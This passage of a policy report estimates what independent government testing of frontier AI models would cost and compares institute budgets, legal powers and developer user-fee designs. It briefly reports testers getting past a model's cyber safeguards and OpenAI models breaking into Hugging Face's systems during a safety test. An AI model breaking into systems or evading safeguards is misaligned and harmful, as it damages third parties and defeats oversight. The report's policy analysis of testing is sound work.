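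Whether a late change voids a result depends on what changed. Further training can add abilities, so earlier ability scores may no longer apply. A new filter around the model doesn't affect an ability test run without filters, but it can void a test of the safeguards. Trajectory Labs, one of Anthropic's outside testers, had developed an attack on an early version of Fable 5's cyber safeguards and needed five days to adapt it to the launch version. If testing had ended before then, the new safeguards would have looked stronger than they were.

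Suppose the developer delivers a retrained checkpoint at the end of day 15. The authority can keep its set-up, but it has to repeat the main runs, read the new transcripts and settle any disagreements again. At the same pace, it would finish on day 28 instead of day 20. Another checkpoint before then would delay it further.

A quicker check is to run the new checkpoint once on each of the 71 tasks and compare the results with the old ones. This would take at most two and a half days at a million tokens a minute. By the same statistics as before, it would detect only changes in the score larger than about 7 to 12 points. That is enough only if the old score was far below the danger threshold.

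A regulator could ask the developer to name a final checkpoint on the first day of testing, and could restart the testing period after any further training. The rule would need an exception for urgent safety fixes, or developers might delay them to keep their launch dates.

Models also change after release. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Updates* reported new biology, cyber and self-improvement assessments for versions that followed the July release. An authority that tested only the first version would have no results of its own for the later ones.

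### Whether a release should wait

For a developer, waiting can cost far more than testing. If a new model would bring in a hypothetical extra $1 billion a year, a 30-day delay would cost about $82 million, compared with about $90,000 in tokens and staff time for the cyber rerun. But the developer loses this revenue only for days that the authority adds to the schedule, and it may add very few if it tests while the developer is finishing its own tests and preparing the launch.

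Delay also affects people who would use the model for defence. In June 2026 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and made it generally available 13 days later. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) argued that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. This objection is serious when attackers already have capable models from other developers, because each week of delay leaves unrepaired flaws that the new model could have found.

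Early access for trusted partners addresses part of the objection. The executive order also directs the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including covered models where appropriate. Most other organisations would still have to wait.

Releasing a model before the results are in carries its own risks. When Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, AISI was still testing its cyber safeguards. Within a few hours of getting access, AISI's testers got the model to answer single questions about hacking that it should have refused. After about two more days, they could sometimes get it to carry out several steps of an attack, but they couldn't reliably get it to complete one. AISI described these as interim results from a "compressed testing window".

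Anthropic could still strengthen Fable 5's safeguards after release. A developer can't do that once a model's weights are public, so a regulator has a much stronger reason to insist on complete results before the weights are released.

Marius Hobbhahn, who heads Apollo, argues that public release is no longer the most important barrier, because a misaligned model could do harm during training or internal testing. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a safety test. OpenAI also told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders had finished testing GPT-5 only after the company was using it widely internally. Hobbhahn wants outsiders to test models during training. This would ease the pressure before launch, but early checkpoints would differ more from the released model than later ones, so the authority would still need a short test before release.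 Periodic assessments of whole companies would also make testing less dependent on launch dates.

Developers have sometimes chosen to wait. Reuters reported in September 2026, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that OpenAI had dropped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short in alignment tests. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. Both companies chose when to stop and could choose when to resume. A delay imposed by a regulator could coincide with a rival's launch, so developers would probably accept it more readily if their rivals had to wait too.

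## A year's estimate set against government budgets

Rerunning AISI's 71 cyber tasks on one model would cost about $90,000 in tokens and staff time. An authority that wants to check every frontier model has to repeat that work for each one, along with similar work in other fields. The authority's yearly cost depends mainly on how many models it tests and how much testing it does beyond the developers' own.

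### Fifteen models in twelve months

Between early December 2025 and early December 2026, Anthropic released at least seven frontier models (Claude Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8, Mythos 5, Mythos 5.1, Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2). OpenAI released at least five (GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra). Google's Gemini 4, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2 bring the total to at least 15, or about one every three and a half weeks.

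This is a minimum because it counts each pair of models that Anthropic launched together, such as Mythos 5 and Fable 5, as one, and leaves out smaller versions and developers such as xAI and Meta. An authority could shorten the list by skipping incremental updates, but a small update can matter, as it did with the later version of Mythos Preview that AISI tested.

### Three programmes and their costs

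The cheapest programme only reruns the developers' automated tests. This estimate uses the seven sets of tasks in AISI's study of token budgets as a proxy for a developer's full test suite.

An independent testing programme includes the same reruns and adds the authority's own elicitation. Specialists run all seven sets again with a second scaffold and give the model five attempts at each of the 20 hardest cyber tasks, with up to a billion tokens per attempt. The authority also pays for its own private tests.

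The full programme adds human studies and better security. It includes two laboratory trials a year, as METR proposes, and a short computer-based study of each model with 160 participants. Staff watch the agents day and night.

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Models per year | 15 | Count of releases |
| Tokens for one pass through the seven sets | 46 billion | Calculated from AISI's limits, assuming every attempt uses its full budget |
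| Price per million tokens | $1.70 | Estimate for Mythos 5, scaled from AISI's costs for Opus |
| Extra for trial runs and grading | 25% | Assumed |
| Person-weeks to rerun the tests | 40 per model | Assumed: 20 for cyber and 20 for the other six sets |
| Person-weeks for elicitation | 80 per model | Assumed: four groups of five people for four weeks |
| Cost of a person-week | $5,000 | AISI's advertised pay and pension, plus an assumed 30% for taxes, offices and equipment |
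| New private tests | $3.6 million a year | Four question sets at the reported $400,000, plus a calculated $2 million for timing experts on long tasks |
| Laboratory trial | $1.9 million | Reported by METR for one trial |
| Computer-based study | $80,000 and 10 person-weeks per model | Assumed: $500 per participant |
| Secure systems | $1 million a year, or $5 million in the full programme | A guess, because institutes don't publish these costs |

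This section converts pounds at $1.33, the rate in Dunya News' *UK government sets out $800 million of AI security funding* (2026). At that rate, an employee costs about $220,000 for a year of 44 working weeks.

The number of person-weeks determines the size of the standing team. Reruns alone take 600 person-weeks a year, enough work for 14 testers, and the estimate adds four people for management and security. Independent testing takes 1,800 person-weeks, or 41 testers, plus nine support staff. The full programme needs 45 testers, the same nine support staff and six more people for monitoring. The fixed cost includes all these salaries, so the separate term for extra staff time in the identity is zero.

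| | Reruns only | Independent testing | Full programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computing per model | $100,000 | $370,000 | $370,000 |
| Human studies per model | none | none | $80,000 |
| Person-weeks per model | 40 | 120 | 130 |
| Standing staff | 18 | 50 | 60 |
| Staff cost per year | $4.0 million | $11.0 million | $13.2 million |
| Tests, trials and secure systems per year | $1.0 million | $4.6 million | $12.4 million |
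| **Total fixed cost per year** | $5.0 million | $15.6 million | $25.6 million |
| **Cost per year for 15 models** | $6.5 million | $21.2 million | $32.4 million |
| **Average cost per model** | $430,000 | $1.4 million | $2.2 million |

Evaluating one more model would cost less than the average, because the authority would already have paid for its tests and secure systems. If the authority hired extra testers for it, a sixteenth model would add about $300,000 to the cost of the rerun programme and just under $1 million to the cost of independent testing.

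The few outside figures available are similar in size to the estimate. *Frontier AI Auditing* gives $1 million or more per audit, and Cottier gives millions of dollars a year. Neither figure confirms the estimate, because both are rough and neither covers exactly the same work.

### Which assumption matters most

Doubling one input at a time shows how much each contributes to the $21.2 million cost of independent testing.

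| Input doubled | Added cost per year |
|---|---|
| Number of models | $14.6 million |
| Staff pay and overheads | $11.0 million |
| Person-weeks per model | $9.0 million |
| Tokens used, or their price | $5.6 million |
| Cost of new tests | $3.6 million |

Over the plausible range for the next few years, the token budget affects the cost more than any other input. Doubling the number of models would add more than doubling anything else, because each model needs both computing and testers, but a year with 30 frontier models would be surprising. Token use could easily rise tenfold, since AISI's cyber scores were still climbing at its highest token limit. That would add $50 million and bring independent testing to about $71 million. The token budget is also the input that an authority can set for itself, though setting it low risks underestimating the models.

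A developer can remove the computing cost by letting the authority use its model for free. OpenAI and Anthropic have promised up to £200 million in model credits to Britain's new AI Biosecurity Lab, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI* (2026). At the estimate's prices, the full amount would pay for nearly 50 years of computing for independent testing. The lab is meant to detect biological threats, so its dependence on the two companies is not a serious problem. A regulator that relied on credits from the companies it was checking would need a guarantee that they couldn't withdraw them after an unwelcome result.

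The estimate also assumes that releases are evenly spaced, but Mythos Preview, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro all appeared in April 2026. Testing all three independently within four weeks would take 90 testers, while 41 could handle the same models spread over a year. Employing the extra 49 permanently would add $10.8 million a year. An authority could instead borrow staff or let some tests run past the release date. There was no reason to hurry with V4 Pro, since anyone can download it and test it at any time.

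### What the US institute has

Congress appropriated up to $10 million for CAISI for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). In a letter to Congress, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation and its co-signatories (ARI, 2026) distinguish this from the $55 million that NIST, CAISI's parent agency, received for all its AI research and measurement science. NIST's total budget was $1.85 billion.

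The administration has asked to raise CAISI's funding from $11.0 million to $28.0 million in fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026, according to *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026). But the same request would cut NIST's laboratory programmes by 14%. The House's version gives those programmes almost exactly the total requested, but the NIST figures don't show how much would go to CAISI. In November, ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) still put the centre's allocation at $10 million a year.

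Only part of the $28 million would pay for testing American frontier models. Gates and Szakal describe work on cyber, chemical and biological threats, which would include such tests. The money would also pay for analysing Chinese models, assessing overall AI progress and promoting the use of American AI abroad.

The Decoder's *US government now has pre-release access to AI models* reports that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models. Dividing $10 million by 40 does not give the price of an evaluation, though the result is $250,000, because the evaluations were not all done in a single budget year and the budget also pays for guidance and standards. Developers may also have supplied some of the computing. Nobody has published how many staff or tokens each evaluation used, and one could be a week of questions or a month of agent tests.

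The centre has since lost much of its leadership. Its director left within days of being hired in April, and the replacement resigned a few months later. The head of NIST is now also acting director. In October, Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relayed a report in The Information that the administration planned to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House, where they would report to the president's science adviser and the national cyber director.

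ABC News also reported that the centre, by then renamed CAISSI, had stopped publishing its research. In August, Congress began asking why it no longer released reports on how safely particular systems performed. Critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the industry, while others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money. Unpublished tests can still inform the government, but outsiders cannot check whether the centre reran a developer's tests or got the same results.

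### What the British institute has

The AI Security Institute gives its budget as £66 million (about $88 million) per financial year and says it has more than 100 technical staff. That budget is consistent with ABC News's report that CAISSI gets about an eighth as much as its British counterpart. The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) cites £360 million of government backing, but that must be a total for several years.

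Much of the money comes from the 2025 Spending Review. Civil Service World's *Spending Review* puts AISI's share at £240 million. The UK government set departments' day-to-day budgets up to 2028–29 and their capital budgets for a year longer. £240 million would be £80 million a year over three years, or £60 million a year over four. AISI's own annual figure lies between the two.

In October 2026 the Chancellor, John Healey, announced another £120 million for AISI. Neither HM Treasury's announcement nor *Budget 2026* (Koopman, 2026), which covers the Budget speech four days later, gives the years over which the money will be spent. If AISI receives it over the two full financial years left in the Spending Review, its annual budget will nearly double, to about £126 million. Spread over four years, the money would add £30 million a year. The same Budget gave £40 million to a new National Agentic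 Security Unit, which will detect and respond to AI systems operating outside their intended controls. That money shouldn't count towards testing before release, because the unit will deal with systems already in use.

AISI's budget pays for testing models and for research on how to align and control AI systems, how they influence people and how society could become more resilient. It has more than £15 million to give in grants. One scheme, the £5 million Challenge Fund, offers outside researchers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. The October money is for testing, research and technical standards. AISI doesn't publish how it divides its budget, but independent testing of 15 models would take about a quarter of its £66 million budget, and the full programme would take 37%.

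AISI also has priority access to public computing worth more than £1.5 billion. This is useful for fine-tuning models whose weights anyone can download, or for tests that need their own processors. It doesn't help much with testing Claude or GPT models, because those run on computers that their developers choose.

With this level of funding, AISI had assessed 30 models by the end of 2025. It published its findings on Mythos Preview six days after Anthropic announced the model, according to The New York Times. Its testers also got past the safeguards on what was then OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. These were independent tests, however, and AISI has not said how often it reruns developers' own tests.

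AISI's position within government is less settled. In July 2026, Computer Weekly reported that the new Burnham government was disbanding AISI's parent department. Lionel Tarassenko, a member of the House of Lords, warned that setting up the department's successor would take 12 months, which he said was equivalent to three generations of frontier models. AISI's budget has grown since then, but a reorganisation can still delay hiring and contracts.

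### The EU and smaller institutes

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose AI models in the EU. In 2025 the Commission said the office had more than 125 staff, including lawyers, economists and people who promote AI research and industry. Only one of the office's units is devoted to AI safety. The independent testing programme would need 50 people, equal to about 40% of the office's staff.

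The Commission can also buy expertise. In 2025 it invited bids for €9.08 million of technical assistance with AI safety, including help with assessing cyber, biological and chemical risks. That is roughly $10 million, enough to fund the rerun programme for a year and a half, or independent testing for about six months. This money is mostly for assessing models and building the tools to do so, unlike the AI Office's headcount.

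Other institutes have much smaller budgets. Canada launched its AI safety institute in November 2024 with C$50 million over five years (about US$7 million a year), part of which funds academic research. In December 2025, Australia committed a total of A$29.9 million (roughly US$20 million) to its own institute. Either country could contribute specialists to joint tests, but these budgets would not cover the independent testing programme.

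### Who can demand a model

Of these authorities, only the Commission has a general legal power to obtain a frontier model for testing. Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, it can require a developer to supply documents and information. If these do not show whether the developer is complying with the law, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate the model under Article 92. It can also evaluate a model to investigate a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the EU as a whole.

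The Commission can demand access to a model through the developer's customer API or by other technical means, including source code, and can appoint independent experts to test it. A developer that refuses access faces a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Act is less useful before a model goes on the market, because Article 2 excludes research, testing and development at that stage. The Commission can force a developer to hand over a model that Europeans already use, but it probably can't demand a month's access to an unreleased one. If a model's weights are made public, access after release may come too late. The Act also doesn't guarantee a good rerun, because the Commission would have to ask for the right checkpoint, scaffold and settings, and be able to tell whether it had received them.

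AISI has no regulatory power, so it cannot obtain a model that a developer would prefer to withhold. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records a minister telling the House of Lords that developers give AISI early access because they respect it. Voluntary access has worked well so far. In April 2026, AISI was the only government body outside the United States to receive Mythos Preview for safety testing.

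Accounts differ on how much developers tell the AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI says its work with companies gives it privileged access to their development approaches. The New York Times reports that AISI's researchers don't receive information about how the leading models are trained. Both could be true if companies share general methods but not the details of a particular model. To rerun a developer's evaluation, AISI would need details of how the model was tested more than details of how it was trained.

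In the United States, CAISI had agreements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI by May 2026. The agreements allow tests in classified settings, and the developers supply versions of their models with reduced safeguards. This access is unusually good, but it depends on the companies' consent, as does testing under Executive Order 14409. The government has used export controls to take models off the market, which puts pressure on developers but doesn't give it a right to test. In September, President Trump asked companies for "tremendous self-policing" under another voluntary pact. According to ABC News, the administration had not said by November how it would monitor that pact.

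### What Congress has proposed

On 25 June 2026 the House Science Committee unanimously advanced Republican congressman Jay Obernolte's bill to establish CAISI in law. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032. Obernolte called this insufficient and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. He said it wasn't yet possible to know exactly how much the centre needed. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, supported a higher figure and promised to work on it later. Obernolte also withdrew an amendment to remove the limit on how many "critical technical experts" the centre could hire.

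On the estimate's assumptions, $20 million a year would pay for independent testing of 13 models if the centre did nothing else. $100 million would cover the full programme three times over. Either amount would only be authorised, and Congress would still have to appropriate it.

The *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (Obernolte and Trahan, 2026), a broader draft, also proposes the larger figure, $100 million a year for fiscal 2027 to 2029. It would let the centre charge fees to recover its costs and pay technical experts up to the Vice President's salary, and would remove a limit of 15 on special appointments at NIST. But it gives the centre's director 27 duties, from detecting AI-generated content to listing occupations that need AI training. The centre would also license private organisations to audit developers. The $100 million would therefore have to cover much more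 than testing models.

The draft, co-written by Lori Trahan, a Democrat, combines new duties for developers with limits on state AI laws. Large developers would have to publish their safety frameworks, and any frontier developer would have to publish its risk assessment results when it released a model. A developer that knowingly made a misleading statement about catastrophic risk could face a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Rerunning an evaluation could produce evidence of such a statement.

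However, the draft doesn't appear to give the centre a right to demand models for that purpose. It describes the centre as assessing AI systems with "publicly available or voluntarily provided information". It also bars federal, state and local governments from regulating an activity using information that a company gave the centre about it. This would encourage companies to be open with the centre. But if the bar covers test results from voluntarily supplied models, a regulator could learn that a danger claim was wrong and be unable to act on the finding. The draft would be clearer if it stated whether the government's own test results count as company information.

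Neither proposal had given the centre new powers by November, when ABC News described the system as voluntary. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported on 24 August that Representative Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to take up the federal bill in September. He also wanted to add rules on containing models, after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems.

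### What each institute could afford

The table compares the institutes' budgets with the estimated cost of testing 15 models a year. It shows the most testing each institute could do if it prioritized this over its other work.

| Institute | Money available | What it could afford | What runs out first |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISSI, current budget | $10 million a year | Reruns only, or independent tests of about three models | Money |
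| CAISSI, requested budget | $28 million a year | Independent testing | Staff |
| AISI | $88 million a year before the new money | Full programme | Access |
| EU AI Office | Its own staff and a contract budget of about $10 million in total | Reruns, and independent tests of a few models | Specialist staff |
| Canadian institute | About $7 million a year | Reruns only, with almost nothing left for research | Money |
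| Australian institute | About $20 million in total | Reruns for about three years | Money |

CAISI's current budget is too small for almost any reasonable version of the estimate. Reruns alone would take 65% of it, and the whole $10 million would pay for only about 45 employees. The centre could concentrate on the three or so models that seemed most dangerous, but it would have to choose them before testing. At $28 million, money would no longer be the main obstacle, but the centre would need time to recruit dozens of specialists, all of them US citizens, without a permanent director.

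AISI has enough money and possibly enough people. The full programme needs 60 staff, and AISI has more than 100 technical staff. But moving 60 of them to testing would hurt its research, and they would be hard to replace. The New York Times reports that many of its employees turned down multimillion-dollar packages from AI companies to work there. The extra £120 million will help only if AISI can find more people willing to do the same.

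A larger budget would not give AISI more time with a model. It had three working days with Opus 4.6. Even if all 41 testers in the independent programme had worked on that model at once, they would have contributed about 25 person-weeks, a fifth of the 120 that the estimate allows. In practice they would have achieved less, because trial runs have to finish before the main runs can start. Even with twice as many staff, AISI could not complete a rerun in the time that developers sometimes give it.

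Unlike AISI, the AI Office has legal power but is short of people who can test models. It has a legal right to access a model and can threaten a fine that a large developer would notice. Its shortage is easier to solve than AISI's lack of legal power, because it can appoint outside experts, while only Parliament can give AISI the power it lacks. Many of the best outside testers also work for developers, so the Commission would have to check for conflicts of interest.

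Governments could save money by dividing the work. AISI and CAISI both tested Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 before release. If one had rerun Anthropic's tests while the other did its own, together they could have covered more. Developers would have to let the institutes exchange results and, for some tests, confidential files. Each government would also have to trust the other's work, which is harder when one of them has stopped publishing it.

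## Paying for review with fees on developers

Testing every frontier model independently would cost about $21 million a year on the estimate above, but the US testing centre has $10 million. A user fee, which regulated companies pay to fund the regulator's review work, could cover the difference. The best-known example funds the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether new medicines can go on sale.

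### How the FDA's drug fees work

In the late 1980s the FDA had too few reviewers for the applications it received. The median review took 29 months, and over 70% of new medicines went on sale abroad first, according to BIO (2026), the biotechnology industry's trade association. Congress responded with the Prescription Drug User Fee Act (PDUFA) of 1992. The Congressional Research Service's *FDA Human Medical Product User Fee Programs* (2024) describes the arrangement as an exchange in which companies pay fees and the FDA commits to goals such as review deadlines.

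Drug companies pay the FDA two kinds of fee. The FDA's *Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments* gives the rates for fiscal 2027, which began on 1 October 2026. A company pays an application fee on submission, before it knows whether the FDA will approve the drug. The fee is $4,600,753 if the application needs clinical data and half that if it doesn't. Once the FDA has approved the drug, the company also pays a program fee of $416,857 a year for each product. Each strength of a drug counts as a separate product, up to five per application.

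The FDA works backwards to these rates from the total it needs:

1. It starts from the previous year's revenue target, leaving out a few temporary items.
2. It adjusts that sum for inflation, new posts, expected workload and the size of its reserves.
3. It assigns 80% of the new target to program fees and 20% to application fees.
4. It divides each share by the number of fees it expects companies to pay.

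The target for fiscal 2026 was $1,556 million, according to the FDA's *Five-Year Financial Plan*, so the program share was $1,245 million. Dividing that share by 2,815 expected fees, a count given in PolicyRisk's *FDA's Annual Prescription Drug Fees Rise to Fund Reviews and Staffing*, produced a fee of $442,213. The other $311 million implies about 66 full application fees at $4,682,003 each. Both rates fell for fiscal 2027. The FDA had forecast that its reserves would exceed the legal maximum of 14 weeks' spending, which requires it to charge less.

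The law limits how the FDA can spend the fees. It can use them to review applications, meet applicants, inspect factories as part of a review, and monitor the safety of approved drugs. It can't use them for generic drugs, which have their own fees, or to check advertisements for drugs already on sale. At first the fees covered only work done between an application and the decision, but Congress has since widened their use.

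The FDA collected $1.458 billion in prescription drug user fees in fiscal 2025, according to its *Financial Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Amendments FY 2025*. Fees paid for 77% of the $1.759 billion it spent on reviewing drugs, up from 7% in 1993, and taxpayers paid for the rest. Together they supported 5,153 staff-years of work. Fees paid for about 4,200 of those, based on the sum of the office-by-office figures in the agency's *Performance Report to Congress Prescription Drug User Fee Act FY 2025*.

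In return, the FDA promises to decide on 90% of standard applications for new drugs within ten months, and on 90% of priority ones within six, counted from the end of an initial check that takes up to 60 days. The FDA met all ten of its review goals for applications received in fiscal 2024. By the end of September 2025 it was meeting eight of the ten for fiscal 2025, with many reviews still under way. A refusal also counts as a decision, and preliminary figures show that 76% of the priority applications filed in fiscal 2024, and 68% of the standard ones, were approved in the first round of review.

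Congress has to renew the law every five years. The current version expires in September 2027, and the FDA can't collect the fees after that without new legislation (Arnold & Porter, *FDA Releases Proposed PDUFA VIII Commitment Letter*, 2026). Negotiations with industry took 127 sessions (Orelli, *BIO 2026*, 2026). On 20 May 2026, the FDA confirmed to patient and consumer groups that the negotiations had ended. In August it published the proposed terms for fiscal 2028 to 2032 and took public comments until 16 October. The final terms are due to Congress by 15 January 2027 (Akin, *PDUFA VIII Pushes Forward*, 2026).

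### What the FDA's fee buys

A drug company designs, runs and pays for its own clinical trials, then submits the data to the FDA. The FDA's doctors, chemists and statisticians analyse the data but do not repeat the trials. In the terms used earlier for AI tests, this is reanalysis. Copying the FDA's fees would therefore pay for review, but it would not produce reruns unless the law required them.

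However, an AI authority could get more for its money. Rerunning a developer's automated tests takes weeks, while repeating a large drug trial means recruiting patients again and following them for months or years. At the estimated $1.4 million per model, one FDA application fee would pay for independent testing of three frontier models.

Human studies are the exception, because a laboratory trial that occupies a team for over a year is much more like a drug trial. An authority would probably have to check the design of a developer's human studies and analyse the results, as the FDA does with clinical data.

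The FDA's review deadlines don't transfer well to AI either. The FDA usually has six or ten months to review a new drug, while AI testers have had days or weeks. Developers that paid a fee would reasonably want a deadline for the authority's conclusion. But the law would also have to guarantee enough time and access for the tests, or the authority could meet its deadline only by testing less.

### Nuclear and platform fees

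The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses reactors, must by law recover about 100% of its annual budget through fees, less certain exclusions, according to its *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). It charges $337 an hour for professional staff time, or $154 for some work on advanced reactors, according to the American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* (2026). Licence holders also pay annual fees to cover the costs that hourly charges don't.

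Annual fees supply 77% of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's fee revenue, close to the 80% that the FDA aims to get from its program fees. PolicyRisk's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission Updates License Fees* puts the year's total at $818.8 million, of which $188.2 million comes from charges for specific services and the rest from annual fees. Each operating power reactor pays $5.55 million a year, or $5.88 million with the charge for storing spent fuel.

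Hourly billing makes an applicant pay for the work it causes. An AI developer that handed over a broken scaffold or incomplete settings would pay for the engineers' extra time, so it would have a reason to prepare its files properly. But the applicant can't predict its bill, and slow work by the regulator raises it. To carry out an executive order, the NRC has now set fixed caps on its service fees. A cap limits what the applicant owes, but someone else has to pay for any work beyond it.

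Under Article 43 of the EU's Digital Services Act, the European Commission charges online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU for the cost of supervising them. The Commission estimates that cost in advance and divides it among the services roughly in proportion to their number of users. No provider pays more than 0.05% of its worldwide net income for the previous year. The 2023 fees raised about €45 million (roughly $50 million).

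Meta and TikTok challenged how the Commission had counted their users, and on 10 September 2025 the EU's General Court annulled the decisions that set their 2023 fees. The court held that the counting method was an essential part of the fee, so the Commission should have set it in a delegated act, a kind of general EU rule, instead of in decisions addressed to individual companies. It did not reject the fee itself, and it left the fees in place for no more than 12 months after the judgments became final so that the Commission could correct the error.

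An AI fee could face similar challenges. Legislators would have to define a frontier model, say when an update counts as a new one, and decide how to measure a developer's users or revenue. If they left those choices to be made in each invoice, a developer could contest every invoice.

### What five developers would pay

Of the 15 frontier models counted earlier, seven came from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, and one each from Google, DeepSeek and Z.ai. The table applies the three designs to these five developers for two yearly totals. $50 million would cover the full testing programme, estimated at $32.4 million, with some room for larger token budgets, and $200 million would also pay for a large research institute.

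The calculations assume that all five developers pay and that all 15 models stay on sale. For the nuclear design, they use the NRC's hourly rate and the independent testing estimate of 120 person-weeks per model, at 37 hours a week. For the EU design, they assume the developers have equal numbers of users.

| Design | Who pays, and when | To raise $50 million | To raise $200 million |
|---|---|---|---|
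| FDA | The developer, on submitting a model and then yearly for each model on sale | $670,000 per new model, plus $2.7 million a year per model on sale | $2.7 million per new model, plus $10.7 million a year per model on sale |
| NRC | The developer, for hours spent on its models, plus an equal annual fee | $1.5 million per model, plus $5.5 million per developer | $1.5 million per model, plus $35.5 million per developer |
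| EU | Each large developer, yearly, in proportion to users | $10 million per developer | $40 million per developer |

The designs would divide a $50 million bill differently. The FDA's design would charge Anthropic $23 million and Google $3 million. The nuclear design would charge Anthropic $16 million and Google $7 million, because part of its fee is the same for every developer.

OpenAI could easily afford any of these sums. Its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year in late November 2026, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Fortune. Under the FDA's design, its share of the $200 million would be $67 million, which is 0.13% of its annual revenue, or about 12 hours' worth. If OpenAI paid the entire $200 million, that would be about a day and a half of revenue.

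The EU's cap would cause problems because it depends on profit. A company that makes a loss for the year pays nothing under the EU formula, however many users it has. Meta has complained about this rule, which leaves profitable platforms to pay more. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion in the third quarter of 2026. Google's parent company, Alphabet, earned about $100 billion in 2024, so its cap would have been about $50 million. If Alphabet were the only one of the five with a large profit, the formula could collect the lower total but not the higher one.

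A charge on revenue would avoid that problem, but the amount owed would depend on how a developer counts its revenue. In September 2026 many outlets put OpenAI's annualized revenue at $70 billion. Axios later reported that this figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does. The same business could therefore owe 40% more if those sales were counted in full than if they were not. The law would also have to specify how much of Google's revenue to attribute to AI, since most of it comes from advertising.

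Collecting from all five developers would also be difficult. Because DeepSeek and Z.ai publish their models' weights, people in the United States can run the models without buying anything from either company. If only the three American developers paid, the same total would have to come from 13 models under the FDA's design. The combined charge per model would rise from $3.3 million to $3.8 million for the lower total, and from $13.3 million to $15.4 million for the higher one. American developers would then pay for tests of their Chinese competitors' models, unless taxpayers covered those tests.

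### Why a fee per model gives unstable income

The simplest AI fee would be a single charge for each new model. Raising $50 million from 15 models would require charging $3.3 million for each. If developers released only ten the next year, the authority would collect $33 million, but most of its costs, such as salaries and secure systems, would stay the same.

The FDA has had this problem with its application fees. The number of paying applications, counted in full-fee equivalents, fell from 81 in fiscal 2019 to 45 in fiscal 2022, then recovered to 68 in fiscal 2025. In fiscal 2024, application fees brought in 25% less than the FDA estimated, but program fees brought in 6% more, so the total was only 0.1% below the estimate. Lachman Consultants' *PDUFA User Fees Announced for 2027* (2026) says the FDA now bases the application fee on a ten-year average of paying applications, which keeps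 one unusual year from changing the fee much.

An AI authority would collect far fewer payments than the FDA, so its fee income would vary more from year to year. If model releases and FDA applications were independent random events, the number each year would typically vary by about the square root of the expected number. That is about four for 15 models, or 26%, and about eight for the 66 application fees that the FDA expected in fiscal 2026, or 12%.

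Releases aren't independent, either, because two companies accounted for 12 of the 15 models. If Anthropic's current pause on general releases lasted a year and it submitted no new models, the authority would lose 7/15 of its income from per-model fees, or $23 million of $50 million. Losing money when a developer is cautious would give the authority a financial reason to want launches to go ahead. A developer could also reduce its bill by combining several improvements into one release, or by calling a new model an update.

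Reserves would help only a little. The FDA has to hold reserves equal to between 10 and 14 weeks of spending. An authority that relied on a fee per model would lose a third of its income, or about 17 weeks' worth, if the number of models fell from 15 to 10. If 80% of its income came from a standing fee, it would lose less than 7%, or between three and four weeks' worth.

An authority should probably charge a standing fee to each developer rather than for each model on sale. Otherwise a developer could save money by withdrawing old models, which the authority may need for comparison or to repeat an earlier test. But with only five developers paying equal fees, the authority would lose a fifth of its standing income if one left the market. The FDA spreads its program fees over about 2,800 products.

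### Whether fees make a regulator dependent

The main objection to user fees is regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the companies it regulates. A regulator that depends on developers' fees may hesitate to delay their products. The Congressional Research Service reports that some critics of the FDA's drug user fees worry about the impartiality of the agency's scientists.

A company pays the application fee before the FDA decides, and the fee goes into a pool that funds the review of every application, so the fees don't pay for approvals directly. Companies have influence because the law authorizing the fees must be renewed. If it lapsed, the FDA would lose the source of 77% of its drug-review spending, so it needs an agreement that industry will support. FDA minutes show the two sides revising the agreement's text together. According to the Congressional Research Service,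 Congress has generally accepted the negotiated terms unchanged.

In the latest talks, for example, the administration wanted to encourage companies to run their first human trials in the United States. BioCentury's *Industry shifts FDA from punitive to reward-based America First PDUFA policy* (2026) reported in April that industry appeared to have turned a proposed $10 million penalty for running them overseas into a $2 million discount for running them at home. Late renewal of the law also adds pressure. Congress renewed it only at the end of September 2022, and the FDA had to use some of its reserves and ask companies to pay quickly, according to Pink Sheet's *US FDA Collects ‘Majority’ Of PDUFA Program Fees After Payment Plea*.

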